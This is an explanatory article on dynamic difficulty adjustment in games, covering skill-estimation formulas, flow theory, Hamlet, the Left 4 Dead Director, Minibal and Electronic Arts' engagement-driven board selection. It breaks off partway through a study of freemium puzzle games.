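# AI game masters: systems that judge human performance and adjust the challenge

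## How a system judges a player and sets the challenge

Dynamic difficulty adjustment means changing a game's challenge automatically according to how the player is doing. A program estimates the player's ability, updates the estimate after each result, and chooses or changes the next task to suit. Action games and mobile puzzles use this method. Online games use similar methods to choose opponents, and tutoring software uses them to choose exercises.

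A person can do the same job. In Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop role-playing game, one participant is the dungeon master (called the game master in other games), who narrates the world, plays the monsters and rules on what the other players may do. A dungeon master who sees the party struggling can quietly weaken the next monster. Sly Flourish's *Dials of Monster Difficulty*, which offers advice for dungeon masters, treats a monster's hit points, the damage it can take before it dies, as adjustable. An ogre may have anywhere from 21 to 91, depending on how hard the fight should be. DMDavid's *How To Adjust Combat Difficulty on the Fly Using the Magic of Roleplaying* mostly avoids changing the numbers once a fight has begun, and recommends having the monsters make worse tactical decisions, such as holding back a big attack.

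### The adjustment loop

A program that takes over this job repeats four steps. It records a result, such as a lost fight or a wrong answer. It updates its skill estimate, a number representing the person's ability. It compares the person's likely success on the next task with a target success rate, the share of attempts the designers want people to win. Then it moves a difficulty lever, which is anything the designers have made adjustable, such as the enemies' health, the supply of ammunition or the starting board of a puzzle. Guo (2024), in *Reframing Game Difficulty in Player-Game Interaction*, points out that such a program changes difficulty only indirectly, by changing the task, because difficulty arises only when a particular player meets that task.

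Some loops consist of nothing more than a rule of thumb. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, trace adaptive training back to the computer-assisted instruction of 1969 and after, and give as a typical rule of that period: if accuracy drops below 70%, slow the presentation by 20%. A more flexible design puts people and tasks on one scale and predicts each result with the logistic formula:

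P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the two are equal the formula gives 0.5, and the further ability rises above difficulty, the closer P comes to 1. After the attempt the program corrects its estimate:

new ability = old ability + K × (result − P)

Here the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move the estimate. Chess players' Elo ratings work this way on a different numerical scale. *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) describes how Elo and TrueSkill, its counterpart for digital games, use past matches to estimate the odds in future ones.

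If a player's estimated ability is 0 and the target success rate is 70%, the program sets a task of difficulty −0.85, because P = 1/(1 + e^−0.85) = 0.70. If the player fails and K = 0.4, the new estimate is 0 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.70) = −0.28. The next task must again lie 0.85 below the estimate, at −1.13, to restore a 70% chance. A success would have raised the estimate by only 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, because the predicted chance of success was already 70%. This asymmetry keeps the estimate steady once the player actually wins seven times in ten, since seven successes add 0.84 and three failures subtract 0.84.

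A large K lets the estimate keep up with a fast learner but also makes it jump after a fluke. If K is small, the estimate needs many results to approach the player's true skill, and a newcomer has none. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs that aim for an even match, lists as one weakness of player modelling that a reliable model requires information about the player, such as a history of interactions. Until the system has that history, it relies on the designers' guess to set the newcomer's challenge.

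A lever can also fail to change the difficulty as much as intended. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a program that edits levels of a shooting game until they reach a target difficulty. A bot plays the level and the program measures how hard it was. If the result is more than 0.06 from the target, the program changes the density of enemy fire in proportion to the gap, which it calculates on the logit scale used for ability and difficulty in the formula above. Adding more fire or more waves of enemies raised the measured difficulty to only about 0.27, while the game's standard level scored 0.573. Weak enemies left the screen quickly, and their unaimed shots rarely came near the ship. Replacing them with stronger types that aim, stay longer and take more hits to kill did raise the difficulty. A designer who looked only at the lever's setting would have thought the level much harder than it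 was.

### What a failure leaves out

The formula counts a failure as 0 whatever the cause. The player in the example may lack skill, but he may also be tired, have a disability that slows his hands, have lost the fight because his internet connection dropped, or have lost on purpose. In every case the estimate falls to −0.28 and the next task gets easier, though an easier task is clearly the right response only to a lack of skill. A weaker enemy does not fix a bad connection. A player who cannot press buttons quickly may need different controls more than weaker opponents, and a tired player will be underrated once he has rested.

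A player can get easier tasks by losing on purpose. If a player deliberately fails three tasks in a row, each with a predicted 70% chance of success, the program's estimate of their ability falls from 0 to −0.84. The program then sets a task of difficulty −1.69, on which a player whose true ability is still 0 has an 84% chance of success. Players of at least one game worked this out and began playing badly just before the levels they found hard.

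Tripathi and Kapralos distinguish adaptivity, the capacity to change what a person faces during use, from what they call instructional intelligence, the capacity to infer what the person understands and why he or she is making errors. They consider the Director of *Left 4 Dead*, which paces the zombie attacks in the 2008 shooter, highly adaptive but with almost no instructional intelligence. They credit tutoring systems with more diagnostic ability because these systems use knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's answers whether he or she has learned a given skill.

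Research prototypes have tried adjusting the challenge using players' self-reports or emotion sensing, which can rely on signals such as heart rate. But Cutting and colleagues knew of no commercial game that adjusted it using anything except players' behaviour and outcomes. Unlike questions, results can be collected without interrupting play.

### Flow and its critics

The formulas give no reason to choose a target of 70% over 50% or 90%. When designers justify a target, they usually appeal to flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete and enjoyable absorption in an activity. In *Flow*, he explains the idea with a diagram of skill against challenge and the example of Alex, a boy learning tennis. At first Alex can barely play, so he enjoys the challenge of just getting the ball over the net. As he improves, the same exercise bores him. If he meets a much better opponent,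 he becomes anxious. The flow channel is the diagonal band between boredom and anxiety, where challenge and skill match. Boredom and anxiety are both unpleasant, so Alex has a motive to get back into the channel, and each time he does, his skill and the challenge are both at a higher level.

The flow channel only loosely matches an adjustment loop. It appealed to people who build these loops because its axes correspond to the two numbers in the logistic formula, and keeping the player in the channel resembles aiming for a target success rate. But Alex escapes boredom by choosing a harder goal himself and escapes anxiety mainly by getting better, whereas the loop makes the choice for him and lowers the challenge. Csikszentmihalyi also warned against expecting the right conditions to produce flow mechanically. How people feel depends on the skills they think they have, which a skill estimate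 computed from wins and losses doesn't measure.

Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024) reviewed the research in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* and concluded that the field has an "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory". Guo's thesis gives the reasons in a chapter on the same question. Researchers have no reliable way to detect flow except questionnaires, and they disagree about how much the match of challenge and skill contributes to it. Designers nonetheless reduce the theory to a fixed success rate, which in some studies is 50%. Players also differ in the difficulty they prefer. Several studies found players who preferred low difficulty to a balanced challenge, while another found experienced players who objected when a game removed challenges. The proposed remedy is to choose the goal of a game first, and then the theory and success rate that serve it.

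Direct tests give the critics a good deal of support. Cutting and colleagues wrote a board game in which a player and a computer opponent compete for coins, and programmed the opponent to steer towards a chosen final score. They assigned 311 people to an opponent that aimed to lose by 15 points, to draw, or to win by 15. Everyone in the easy group won the last match and 94% of the hard group lost it, so the steering worked. Yet the easy, balanced and hard groups showed no statistically significant differences in average enjoyment score (39.3, 38.2 and 37.5) or in the share who chose to play again when they no longer had to (20%, 29% and 30%). Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, ran a similar experiment over five matches with 309 people. Players perceived the opponent that aimed to draw as the most balanced, but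 balance again made no difference to how they behaved. Nunes, in a master's thesis, used an Elo rating to adjust a single-player shooting game and found no significant differences among 30 players, too few to prove much either way.

None of this refutes flow theory. The 311 players in the larger experiment were paid, they spent about seven minutes on a game that was new to them, and the opponent tracked their skill so closely that hardly anyone's results improved. If people mostly enjoy getting better, the design removed what they would have enjoyed. Deterding and Cutting add that flow theory is too loosely specified to test severely, which also makes it a poor source for a target number. Cutting and colleagues summarise earlier work on an online maths game, which found that people played longer the easier it was. A follow-up found the expected peak at moderate difficulty only when players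 had picked the difficulty themselves. A target of 70% is therefore a guess about one game and its players, and designers have to test it in that game.

### Measured difficulty and felt difficulty

"Difficulty" has two meanings. Measured difficulty is the chance of failing, which the loop adjusts. Felt difficulty is how hard players say the task was.

Guo used a tile-matching game to compare failure with felt difficulty. Thirty-six people played four or five levels each, 170 plays in all, and rated every level. Players tended to rate the levels they failed as harder, but the correlation was only 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The 26 stronger players were given a level designed to be impossible to win. Twenty-five of them lost, yet only 14 of the 26 called it hard; nine said medium and three said easy. In interviews, just two of the 36 agreed that success means a level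 is easy and failure means it is hard. One player explained, "I failed because I was careless just now, this level is not difficult". Others put their wins down to luck or effort. Because the 170 plays come from only 36 people, the correlations are less certain than they would be with 170 separate players, but the interviews also suggest that failing a level is different from finding it hard.

The relationship between the two kinds of difficulty seems to depend on the game. In *Atari Games Challenge*, Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues (2026) had 19 students play three old Atari games at three difficulty settings. In *Boxing*, harder settings lowered the players' sense of mastery, apparently through their effect on the score. In the shooter *Turmoil*, harder settings raised the sense of challenge regardless of the score, and players later said they had judged the challenge by the number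 of enemies and often ignored the points. In *Word Zapper*, a spelling game with meteorites, the setting affected neither mastery nor challenge, probably because many players had not understood the rules. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that a system that adjusts difficulty by score alone would be using roughly the right signal in *Boxing* and the wrong one in *Turmoil*.

### Objectives and proxy measures

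Designers can tune the loop for enjoyment, learning, engagement or revenue. Engagement means how much people use a product, measured in rounds, minutes or days, and revenue comes from purchases, subscriptions and advertising. These objectives can coincide, but they don't have to. Guo's review found that in games built for training or education, adjusting the challenge tended to help with the training goal but not to improve players' experience over other designs.

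Enjoyment and learning are hard to observe, so companies measure retention and churn instead. Retention is the share of people who come back after a set time, such as a week after installing a game. Churn means leaving for good, but companies can't observe that directly, so they count people as churned after a set period without use. Under a fourteen-day rule, this would include a player who stops for a three-week holiday and then returns. To choose between designs, a company runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, this is a sound way to learn which version caused more play.

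More play is not necessarily a good thing. Minutes played are a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for what the designers want. Suppose an A/B test compares a 70% target with a 60% target, and the harder version adds four minutes a day. Players may have enjoyed those minutes, or they may have spent them retrying a level they had come to resent, and the count would be the same. Guo's results make the second possibility realistic. Failure correlated with players' ratings of their own engagement (0.44) but hardly at all with their ratings of the experience (0.07), and 28 of the 36 people said that failing made them want to try again. A company that tuned such a game for retries would have a reason to make people fail more, even though they might not like it. Tripathi and Kapralos see the same danger in tutors that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns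 by trial and error to raise a score. If the score reflects surface performance, the program can raise it without improving the student's understanding.

### Fairness, transparency, trust and engagement

Every system built on this loop raises questions of fairness, transparency and trust. Fairness concerns whether the estimate is right, and whether it is equally right for people who play tired, with a disability or over a poor connection. Transparency concerns whether anyone tells people that a program is judging them and adjusting the challenge. Trust concerns whether people believe the judgement and accept the adjustment once they know about it.

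Dungeon masters already argue about all three. DMDavid remarks that players typically never learn whether the dungeon master adjusted a monster before the fight or during it. In *Would you change a monster's hit points mid-fight?*, a thread on the role-playing forum EN World, one contributor says a dungeon master should make such changes only without the players' knowledge, and that doing so is generally not cheating. Another accepts a dungeon master who announces that the story comes first, but calls it "terrible" to promise a fair game and then change the numbers.

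A system that keeps people engaged may be serving them or merely increasing the time they spend. Its own records can't show which, because they contain only results and time spent. Finding out requires outside evidence, such as a test of what students can do without the tutor, or what players report about the hours they spent.

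## Early automatic difficulty in Hamlet and Left 4 Dead

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2004) describes Hamlet, a research system that Hunicke and Chapman built into the engine of Valve's first-person shooter *Half-Life*. Hamlet forecasts whether the player is about to run out of something they need, then adjusts the supply or the enemies, without estimating the player's general skill. The Director in Valve's *Left 4 Dead* (2008) also changes what players face, but does so to alternate tension with rest.

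### How Hamlet predicts a shortfall

Hunicke and Chapman borrowed their method from inventory theory, the mathematics of how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. A player in a shooter carries a stock of health, ammunition and weapons. The player adds to it by exploring and by searching dead enemies, and uses it up by fighting. A shortfall occurs when demand exceeds what the player has left.

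For health, the demand is damage. Hamlet records how much damage the player takes from moment to moment and computes the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the amounts vary. Over t seconds the expected total is tμ and its standard deviation is σ√t. The sum of many independent random amounts approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the chance that damage will exceed the player's remaining health is:

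P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((health − tμ) / (σ√t))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose a player with 45 points of health has been losing 2 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over the next 15 seconds, the expected damage is 30, with a standard deviation of about 23, and the chance of a shortfall is 26%. Over 30 seconds, the chance of a shortfall is 68%. If the game leaves a health pack worth 15 points where the player will pick it up at once, the chance of a shortfall over 15 seconds drops to 10%.

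The calculation takes little enough computation to run during play, but it assumes that the chance of being hit is constant and that one hit doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption often fails in gunfights, because a player caught in the open tends to take several hits in a row. Total damage then varies more than σ√t allows, and the formula understates the danger in cases like the 15-second example, where expected damage is still below the player's health. Hunicke and Chapman call the forecast a crude indicator and say it works best for the near future.

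A single bad forecast is also weak evidence that a player needs help. The designers looked for "flailing", in which a player repeatedly gets into situations that their current supplies can't get them out of. Their example is a player with 45% health who enters a fight against four enemies and keeps dying while most of the enemies are still standing.

### Changing the game out of sight

Hunicke and Chapman planned two kinds of adjustment. Reactive changes affect things already in play, such as by making an attacking enemy less accurate. They work quickly, but an enemy that suddenly starts missing can look odd. Proactive changes affect things the player hasn't met yet. Hamlet could weaken the enemies waiting in the next room, put more ammunition on their bodies, or replace them with a type the player has beaten before. Players are less likely to notice these changes, but the effect is harder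 to predict because it comes later. In the worst case, the game has to compensate for its own earlier adjustment in the middle of a fight, and its behaviour becomes erratic.

*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (2020) similarly recommends hiding adjustments by making them while the player is dead, between scenes, or to things the player has not yet seen, and by keeping them small and infrequent.

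Hamlet was also meant to assign each intervention a cost based on where the player was, how often they had died there, how many times they had repeated the fight and how much help they had already had. Designers could combine costs and actions into a policy. One policy, the Comfort Zone, aims to keep players at about 50% health, with occasional dips to 25% and peaks of 75%. The Discomfort Zone, for experienced players, makes supplies scarce and enemies accurate, so that players spend most of the game fighting back from 15 or 20% health.

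The 2004 paper contains no player results. It proposes fitting players with heart-rate monitors and counting the system a success if they survived longer in the adjusted game and stayed equally aroused. Hunicke followed it with a player study in 2005. *Skilled Experience Catalogue* (Glavin and Madden, 2018) reports that, in the preliminary results, players performed better and kept their sense of agency and accomplishment. *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling* (2021) also credits Hunicke with the view that adjustment can preserve this sense. The better performance is unsurprising, because giving health to players who are about to die should keep them alive longer. The finding about accomplishment matters more, but Glavin and Madden's summary doesn't include the number of players or whether they noticed the help, and players who don't notice it can easily feel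 they won unaided.

### The Left 4 Dead Director

In *Left 4 Dead*, four players called Survivors fight through crowds of zombies, called the Infected, to reach a safe room. *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, a presentation by Booth, one of the game's developers at Valve, explains how the Director paces the attacks. The Director keeps a number labelled "emotional intensity" for each Survivor. The number rises when the Infected injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when the player is incapacitated or gets pulled or pushed off a ledge. It also rises when an Infected dies nearby, with closer deaths raising it more. It decays towards zero over time, except while Infected are actively engaging that player.

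The Director takes the highest of the four numbers and uses it to run a cycle:

1. During the build-up, it creates the full range of ordinary threats until intensity crosses a peak threshold. These include stray zombies, mobs of 20 to 30, and special Infected with abilities such as pouncing on a lone player.
2. It keeps up the full threat for another 3 to 5 seconds.
3. It then stops sending new mobs and special Infected, and waits for intensity to fall out of the peak range. This lets the current fight finish before the rest begins.
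4. The rest lasts 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has travelled far enough towards the next safe room. The build-up then starts again.

Booth took the pattern from *Counter-Strike*, an earlier Valve shooter in which quiet stretches give way to unpredictable bursts of combat. He considered constant fighting tiring and long inactivity boring. Within the cycle, mobs arrive at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds on normal difficulty, and three-quarters of them come from behind the team.

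The cycle has no target success rate. A skilled team that kills a crowd at close range can push its intensity to the peak without losing much health, and it gets a rest just as a struggling team would. The Director places the most dangerous enemies before play begins, spacing boss encounters along the route and assigning a Tank, a Witch or nothing to each one. The pacing cycle doesn't affect these encounters, so a team that has barely survived a mob can still meet a Tank.

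Weaker teams may still get some relief as a side effect. Suppose a strong team takes 120 seconds to reach the peak and a weak team takes 40. If each then has 4 seconds of sustained threat, 10 seconds of fading and 35 seconds of rest, the strong team spends 73% of the cycle under full threat and the weak team 49%. Strong teams may also shorten their rests by advancing quickly. But the Director never calculates either team's chance of reaching the safe room, and it does nothing to bring those chances closer together.

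Because the Director uses the highest intensity in the group, one overwhelmed player gives all four a quieter period, even though the other three may have wanted more to do. The intensity value is also only a guess about emotion, since a calm expert surrounded by dying zombies can get the same value as a frightened beginner. Booth (2009), in *Replayable Cooperative Game Design*, called the estimate "crude" but said that the resulting pacing worked. As evidence that the game's techniques worked, he cited more than 2.5 million retail copies sold in six months and over 40 industry awards. Those figures show that people liked the game, but not how much of its success came from the Director rather than the cooperative play, the enemies or the setting.

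### The objection about lost mastery

If a game gets easier after a failure, beating it may no longer show that the player has learned to do something difficult. Hamlet is open to this objection, while Left 4 Dead's Director mostly avoids it. Making a game easier after a failure also rewards players who fail on purpose.

de Araujo and Feijó, in *Evaluating dynamic difficulty adaptivity in shoot'em up games*, give an example of each problem. In *Mario Kart 64*, rival racers slow down when the player is doing badly and speed up when the player is doing well. A player who has worked this out can hang back on purpose and then race properly in the last laps, before the rivals have had time to adapt. In the shooter *Max Payne*, dying too often in one section can change the number and position of the enemies. Each death had taught the player where those enemies stood and how to deal with them. Once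 the game moves or removes them, part of that knowledge is useless, and the player never finds out whether the plan would have worked.

Making a game harder as the player succeeds can also undermine achievement. In the role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, enemies become stronger as the player's character gains levels. A character can gain levels by practising skills that are little use in a fight, and then meet enemies it lacks the equipment to beat. De Araujo and Feijó also point out that it is odd to meet roadside bandits better equipped than the hero.

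The designers reply that adjustment should help people who are stuck and leave everyone else alone. Jason Rubin, the lead designer of *Crash Bandicoot*, said the game helped players who died often so that it could assist weaker players without changing for better ones. Hunicke and Chapman likewise wanted to support players without removing negative feedback or making everything easy. Under the Comfort Zone policy, the game would weaken enemies only after they had repeatedly overwhelmed the player, leaving room for ordinary trial and error. An assisted win may also be the only way for someone who would otherwise quit to reach the later levels and keep practising.

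This works well for players who are truly stuck, but it leaves others with an incentive to fail on purpose. Requiring five deaths before helping makes deliberate failure more tedious than requiring one, but a patient player can still do it. Concealment makes the trick harder to discover, but it also lets people believe that they beat the original challenge. Separate experiments have examined what changes when players are told about the adjustment. De Araujo and Feijó mention another solution, from the designer Jenova Chen, whose game *flOw* lets players alter the difficulty through choices they make while playing. Players can still take an easy route, but they know they chose it.

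Part of the disagreement is about what players are supposed to master. The complaint about *Max Payne* is based on the assumption that learning a fixed arrangement of enemies is a worthwhile achievement. Booth saw memorisation as a defect, arguing that players who know where everything is settle on one optimal strategy, stop cooperating and turn the game into a race. *Left 4 Dead* changes its population on every run, so it tests how well players cope with surprise, and that skill remains useful when the arrangement changes. In a game built around perfecting a known sequence, the same change would make much of the player's practice useless.

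### Whether adaptation improves play

Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that adaptive difficulty improves performance than that people enjoy it. Robb and Zhang (2022), in *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game*, assigned 221 people to one of three versions of a game. The difficulty adjusted to the player's performance in one, stayed constant in another, and rose regardless of performance in the third. The adaptive group performed significantly better, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or flow.

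The earlier studies that Robb and Zhang review had mixed results. In one with 90 players, those who called themselves casual, only 19 of the total, enjoyed the adaptive version more, while experienced players preferred difficulty that simply rose over time. In a memory game, people performed better with automatic adjustment but had more fun when they controlled the difficulty themselves. Better scores are ambiguous evidence, because an adaptive game can raise them by becoming easier. A study of a game for learning Spanish is more persuasive. It found that adaptation improved learning outcomes, although it made no significant difference to motivation.

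*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting* (Gold and Dhou, 2026) tested adaptation in a brawler, a game of fast hand-to-hand fights against waves of enemies. Dynamic scripting gives each enemy tactic a weight, and enemies use tactics with larger weights more often. If approaching, attacking and retreating had weights of 50, 30 and 20, an enemy would attack 30% of the time. After an encounter, the program compared the damage the player had dealt and taken. It then raised the weights of tactics that had worked for the enemy and lowered the others, within a fixed range. Enemy health, speed, strength and numbers were the same in both versions of the game.

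Forty-two people recruited online each played one version for a few minutes, answering questions before and after about concentration, challenge and immersion, three components of flow. Gold and Dhou publish no flow scores or test statistics, so the size of any difference between the versions is unknown. They suggest that the session may have been too short for players to notice the changes consciously, and that enemies which vanish within seconds leave little time for a new tactic to matter. With roughly 21 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. It also did not record how well people played, so it can't show whether adaptation improved their performance. It did show that the weights could change during fast combat without making enemies behave erratically.

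The update rule favours whatever hurts the player, and only the fixed range limits it, so a beginner who can't handle a particular attack could meet more of it. Earlier versions of dynamic scripting addressed this problem. Glavin and Madden describe one called top culling, in which the program stops using any tactic whose weight exceeds a limit, so the player's opponent has to use weaker ones. The limit moves with the results to keep the fight even. In the original tests, on a simulation resembling the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate*, top culling was the best of three balancing methods and the only one that could force an even game against inferior tactics.

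Glavin and Madden's system adjusts how well a computer opponent shoots. They trained the opponent over 100 games and saved its aiming strategy after every 100 deaths, which produced 90 stages of skill from novice to practised shot. If the opponent gets more than five kills ahead in a match, it goes back one stage each time it kills the other player until the gap closes. If it falls more than five behind, it moves forward. A wider margin would make the changes less obvious, but they would take longer to help. The system closely matched computer-controlled players at five skill levels, but these tests can't show whether a human player would find the match fair.

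### Minibal's search for an even game

*Minibal* addresses the same problem in board games such as chess by changing the goal the program uses to choose each move. It keeps no record of the opponent and doesn't estimate their skill.

An ordinary game program uses minimax search. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, gives each resulting position a value, and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Positive values favour the program, negative values favour the opponent, and zero is level. The program plays the move with the highest value. The first version of Minibal instead plays the move whose value is closest to zero. The second version plays the move with the lowest value that isn't negative, or the one closest to zero if every value is negative.

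If three moves have values of +0.60, +0.10 and −0.05, ordinary minimax plays the first, Minibal's second version plays the +0.10 move, and its first version plays the −0.05 move. The difference between the last two looks trivial, but it had a large effect in the tests. The researchers gave each method strong position-evaluators and set it against ordinary minimax with much weaker ones, in 800 matches of each of seven games. With 20 seconds of search per move, the strong side had these results:

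| Method used by the strong side | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary minimax | 94.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Minibal, closest to zero | 1.2% | 30.1% | 69.5% |
| Minibal, lowest non-negative value | 21.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |

The researchers suspect the first version lost so often because it kept choosing slightly losing positions, and each one gave the weaker side another chance to win. The second version came close to an even split, with more than half the games drawn.

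The second version failed to keep games balanced against a much weaker opponent, a basic search program with no position-evaluator. With 20 seconds per move, the second version's wins exceeded its losses by 38 percentage points. Cutting the search to one second reduced the gap to about 2 points, but choosing the right search time depends on knowing roughly how weak the opponent is, and Minibal was designed to work without that information.

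The second version can also choose a move it evaluates as slightly favourable over a certain win, and may then lose the game. A human opponent who noticed the missed win would have good reason to think the program was going easy on them. Making it always take a proven win raised the gap between its wins and losses from −3 to about +10 percentage points. This made the games somewhat less even but gave opponents less reason to doubt their wins.

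All the opponents were programs. *Minibal* infers that closer games and more frequent wins would keep people playing and help them learn, but the earlier coin-game experiments found that an evenly matched opponent made no significant difference to enjoyment or to whether people kept playing. One advantage of Minibal over a stored skill estimate is that a player who is tired today doesn't carry a lower rating into tomorrow's game. The drawback is that players can learn little about their progress from the results. Someone who improves over a month may keep getting roughly even results, because the program plays better as they do.

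## Puzzle games that set difficulty to keep people playing

In a match-three puzzle such as *Candy Crush Saga*, the player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of the same colour, which then disappear. Each level has a goal, such as reaching a certain score in a limited number of moves, and the player must complete it to unlock the next level. Many of these games are free and earn money from advertising and small purchases, so the company loses income when a player leaves. Some companies therefore choose each board according to how likely the player is to leave. They value the kind of even contest Minibal seeks only if it keeps people playing.

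### Electronic Arts' model of levels and attempts

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe a system they built at the publisher Electronic Arts and ran in a match-three game with more than 200 levels. They criticise earlier methods as greedy because a system like Hamlet helps the player out of immediate trouble without working out how much help would be best over the whole game. Their system maximises engagement, measured as the total number of rounds played, across all levels.

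The model is a graph in which each point stands for one attempt at one level. A player on the third attempt at level 40 can go to one of three places. A win followed by more play leads to the first attempt at level 41, and a loss followed by more play leads to the fourth attempt at level 40. After either result, the player may also leave for good. If w is the chance of winning, cW the share of winners who leave and cL the share of losers who leave, the three probabilities are:

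- next level: w(1 − cW)
- retry: (1 − w)(1 − cL)
- leaving: w·cW + (1 − w)·cL

Electronic Arts estimated cW and cL from past play, counting anyone who stayed away for seven days as having left. It calculated one pair of rates for each attempt at each level, without estimating players' skill or accounting for their age and playing habits. If many people have given up after their tenth attempt at level 40, the system treats everyone who reaches that point as likely to leave, including an expert who has lost nine times because of unlucky boards.

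### Why the best board is the hardest or the easiest

Let R be the number of rounds a player can be expected to play from a given point onwards. Then:

R = w(1 − cW)·R(next level) + (1 − w)(1 − cL)·R(retry) + 1

The final 1 is the current round. The other two terms are the rounds that follow a win and a loss, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who leaves adds nothing more. Collecting the terms that contain w gives:

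R = w × [(1 − cW)·R(next level) − (1 − cL)·R(retry)] + (1 − cL)·R(retry) + 1

This is a straight line in w, so a moderate board can never beat both the easiest and the hardest. If the expression in square brackets is positive, every increase in the chance of winning adds rounds, and the easiest board available is best. If it is negative, the hardest is best.

Some invented numbers show how the choice flips. Suppose that 2% of winners leave and that the next level leads to 40 more rounds, so a win is worth 0.98 × 40 = 39.2. On an early attempt, only 1% of losers leave, and a retry leads to 43 rounds because the player has more attempts at this level as well as the later levels ahead. A loss is worth 0.99 × 43 = 42.6, which is more than a win, so the program picks the hardest board. On a late attempt, 25% of losers leave, and a retry leads to only 37 rounds because the player may well give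 up on the attempts after that. A loss is worth 0.75 × 37 = 27.8, so the program picks the easiest board.

If the available boards have win rates from 0.15 to 0.75, the hardest board on the early attempt yields 43.1 expected rounds and the easiest yields 41.0. On the late attempt, the hardest yields 30.5 and the easiest yields 37.3. If a retry were still worth 43 rounds, the program would keep choosing the hardest board until about 9% of players who lost were leaving.

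R at each point depends on R at later points, so the program calculates it backwards from the end of the game, a method called dynamic programming. Xue and colleagues gave finishing the last level a value of zero, because no rounds follow it. A retry on that level is therefore always worth more than a win, so the formula selects the hardest board for every attempt. If a tenth of players quit after each loss, a player on the last level plays about 4.3 rounds on average with boards that have a 15% win rate, compared with 1.3 with boards that have a 75% win rate.

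A limit on attempts helps the player. The model stops at the thirtieth attempt and assigns that point a value of one round. Just before the limit, a retry is worth at most one round, so the model gives the easiest board to anyone with much of the game still ahead. Xue and colleagues added the limit partly to stop the program from keeping players on one level for an unrealistic number of attempts.

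They had a sensible reason for counting rounds, since a program that maximised progress could make every level trivial and rush people to the end. But if one player finishes happily and another quits in disgust after the same number of rounds, both add the same amount to their measure.

The rule of extremes also depends on an assumption stated by Xue and colleagues that cW and cL do not change with w. This means that someone who loses on a nearly hopeless board is no more likely to quit than someone who loses on an easy one. If losers quit more often on harder boards, the straight line becomes a curve. In the early-attempt example, if the share of losers who leave were 10% × (1 − w), which is 8.5% on the hardest board and 2.5% on the easiest, the best win rate would be about 56%, and the hardest board would be the worst available choice.

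### A lever hidden in the starting board

The game generates each starting board from a random seed, a number from 0 to 99. Some seeds put many pieces of one colour close together, which makes matches easier to find. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest, so they would need an average of 1.3 attempts to win with the easiest and 6.7 with the hardest. Electronic Arts measured these rates during a limited early release. In the full release, the game requested a seed from a server before each round. The server picked at random from the five seeds best suited to the desired win rate, so that players would not keep getting the same board.

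Xue and colleagues needed to adjust difficulty without players noticing. They could have lowered a level's target score, but someone retrying the level would see the change, and a win would feel less like an accomplishment. Instead, the server chose the starting board. Starting boards vary anyway, so players cannot tell a chosen board from a lucky or unlucky one. This secrecy can also make players suspicious, and some later sued Electronic Arts, claiming that its FIFA football games secretly adjusted difficulty.

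The company began an A/B test two weeks after the worldwide release. The control group got random seeds, as in the original game. The test had three phases, with a growing share of players on the adjusted version. The first two phases lasted about a month each, and the third had been running for about four months when Xue and colleagues wrote. The table shows the increase over the control group, first on iPhones and iPads, then on Android.

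| Share of players on the adjusted version | Increase in rounds | Increase in minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4.4%, 4.5% | 4.4%, 4.8% |
| 40% | 7.0%, 7.9% | 7.9%, 9.0% |
| 70% | 7.2%, 6.3% | 8.0%, 7.3% |

Minutes played rose about as much as rounds played, so people were spending more time on the game, not just finishing rounds faster. Revenue from purchases did not differ significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mainly keeps players who were about to leave, and that such players are less likely to spend money.

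The test is good evidence that the system made people play more, but weaker evidence of how it did so. The published figures are daily totals, which could rise because fewer people quit or because those who stayed needed more attempts. Xue and colleagues don't report the two groups' win rates or how often the server chose hard boards. Their explanation about saved players suggests that the gain came from easier boards, as does their remark that designers should lower a level's standard difficulty if the system repeatedly recommends easier boards for it. But the formula also predicts extra rounds from hard boards on early attempts, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from those.

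### Easier boards for people who had stopped playing much

In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (2025), Ascarza, Netzer and Runge analysed a system that could make a free match-three game easier but not harder. An unnamed company ran the system and gave them the records.

The game has several obstacles that players can pay to remove. A player can hold up to five lives, loses one with each failure and gets one back every 30 minutes. From level 40 onwards, a "gate" every 20 levels requires the player to wait five days or pay about $1 to continue. Players can spend coins on lives, passage through gates, and "extras" that make a board easier. Everyone starts with 70 free coins and can buy more with real money.

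The company expected an easier game to earn less. Across the first 100 levels, difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with the chance that a player paid in a round. It also had a correlation of 0.88 with departures, measured as the share of players who reached a level but never got past it. The experiment, unlike these correlations, showed what happens when the company makes the same level easier for some people.

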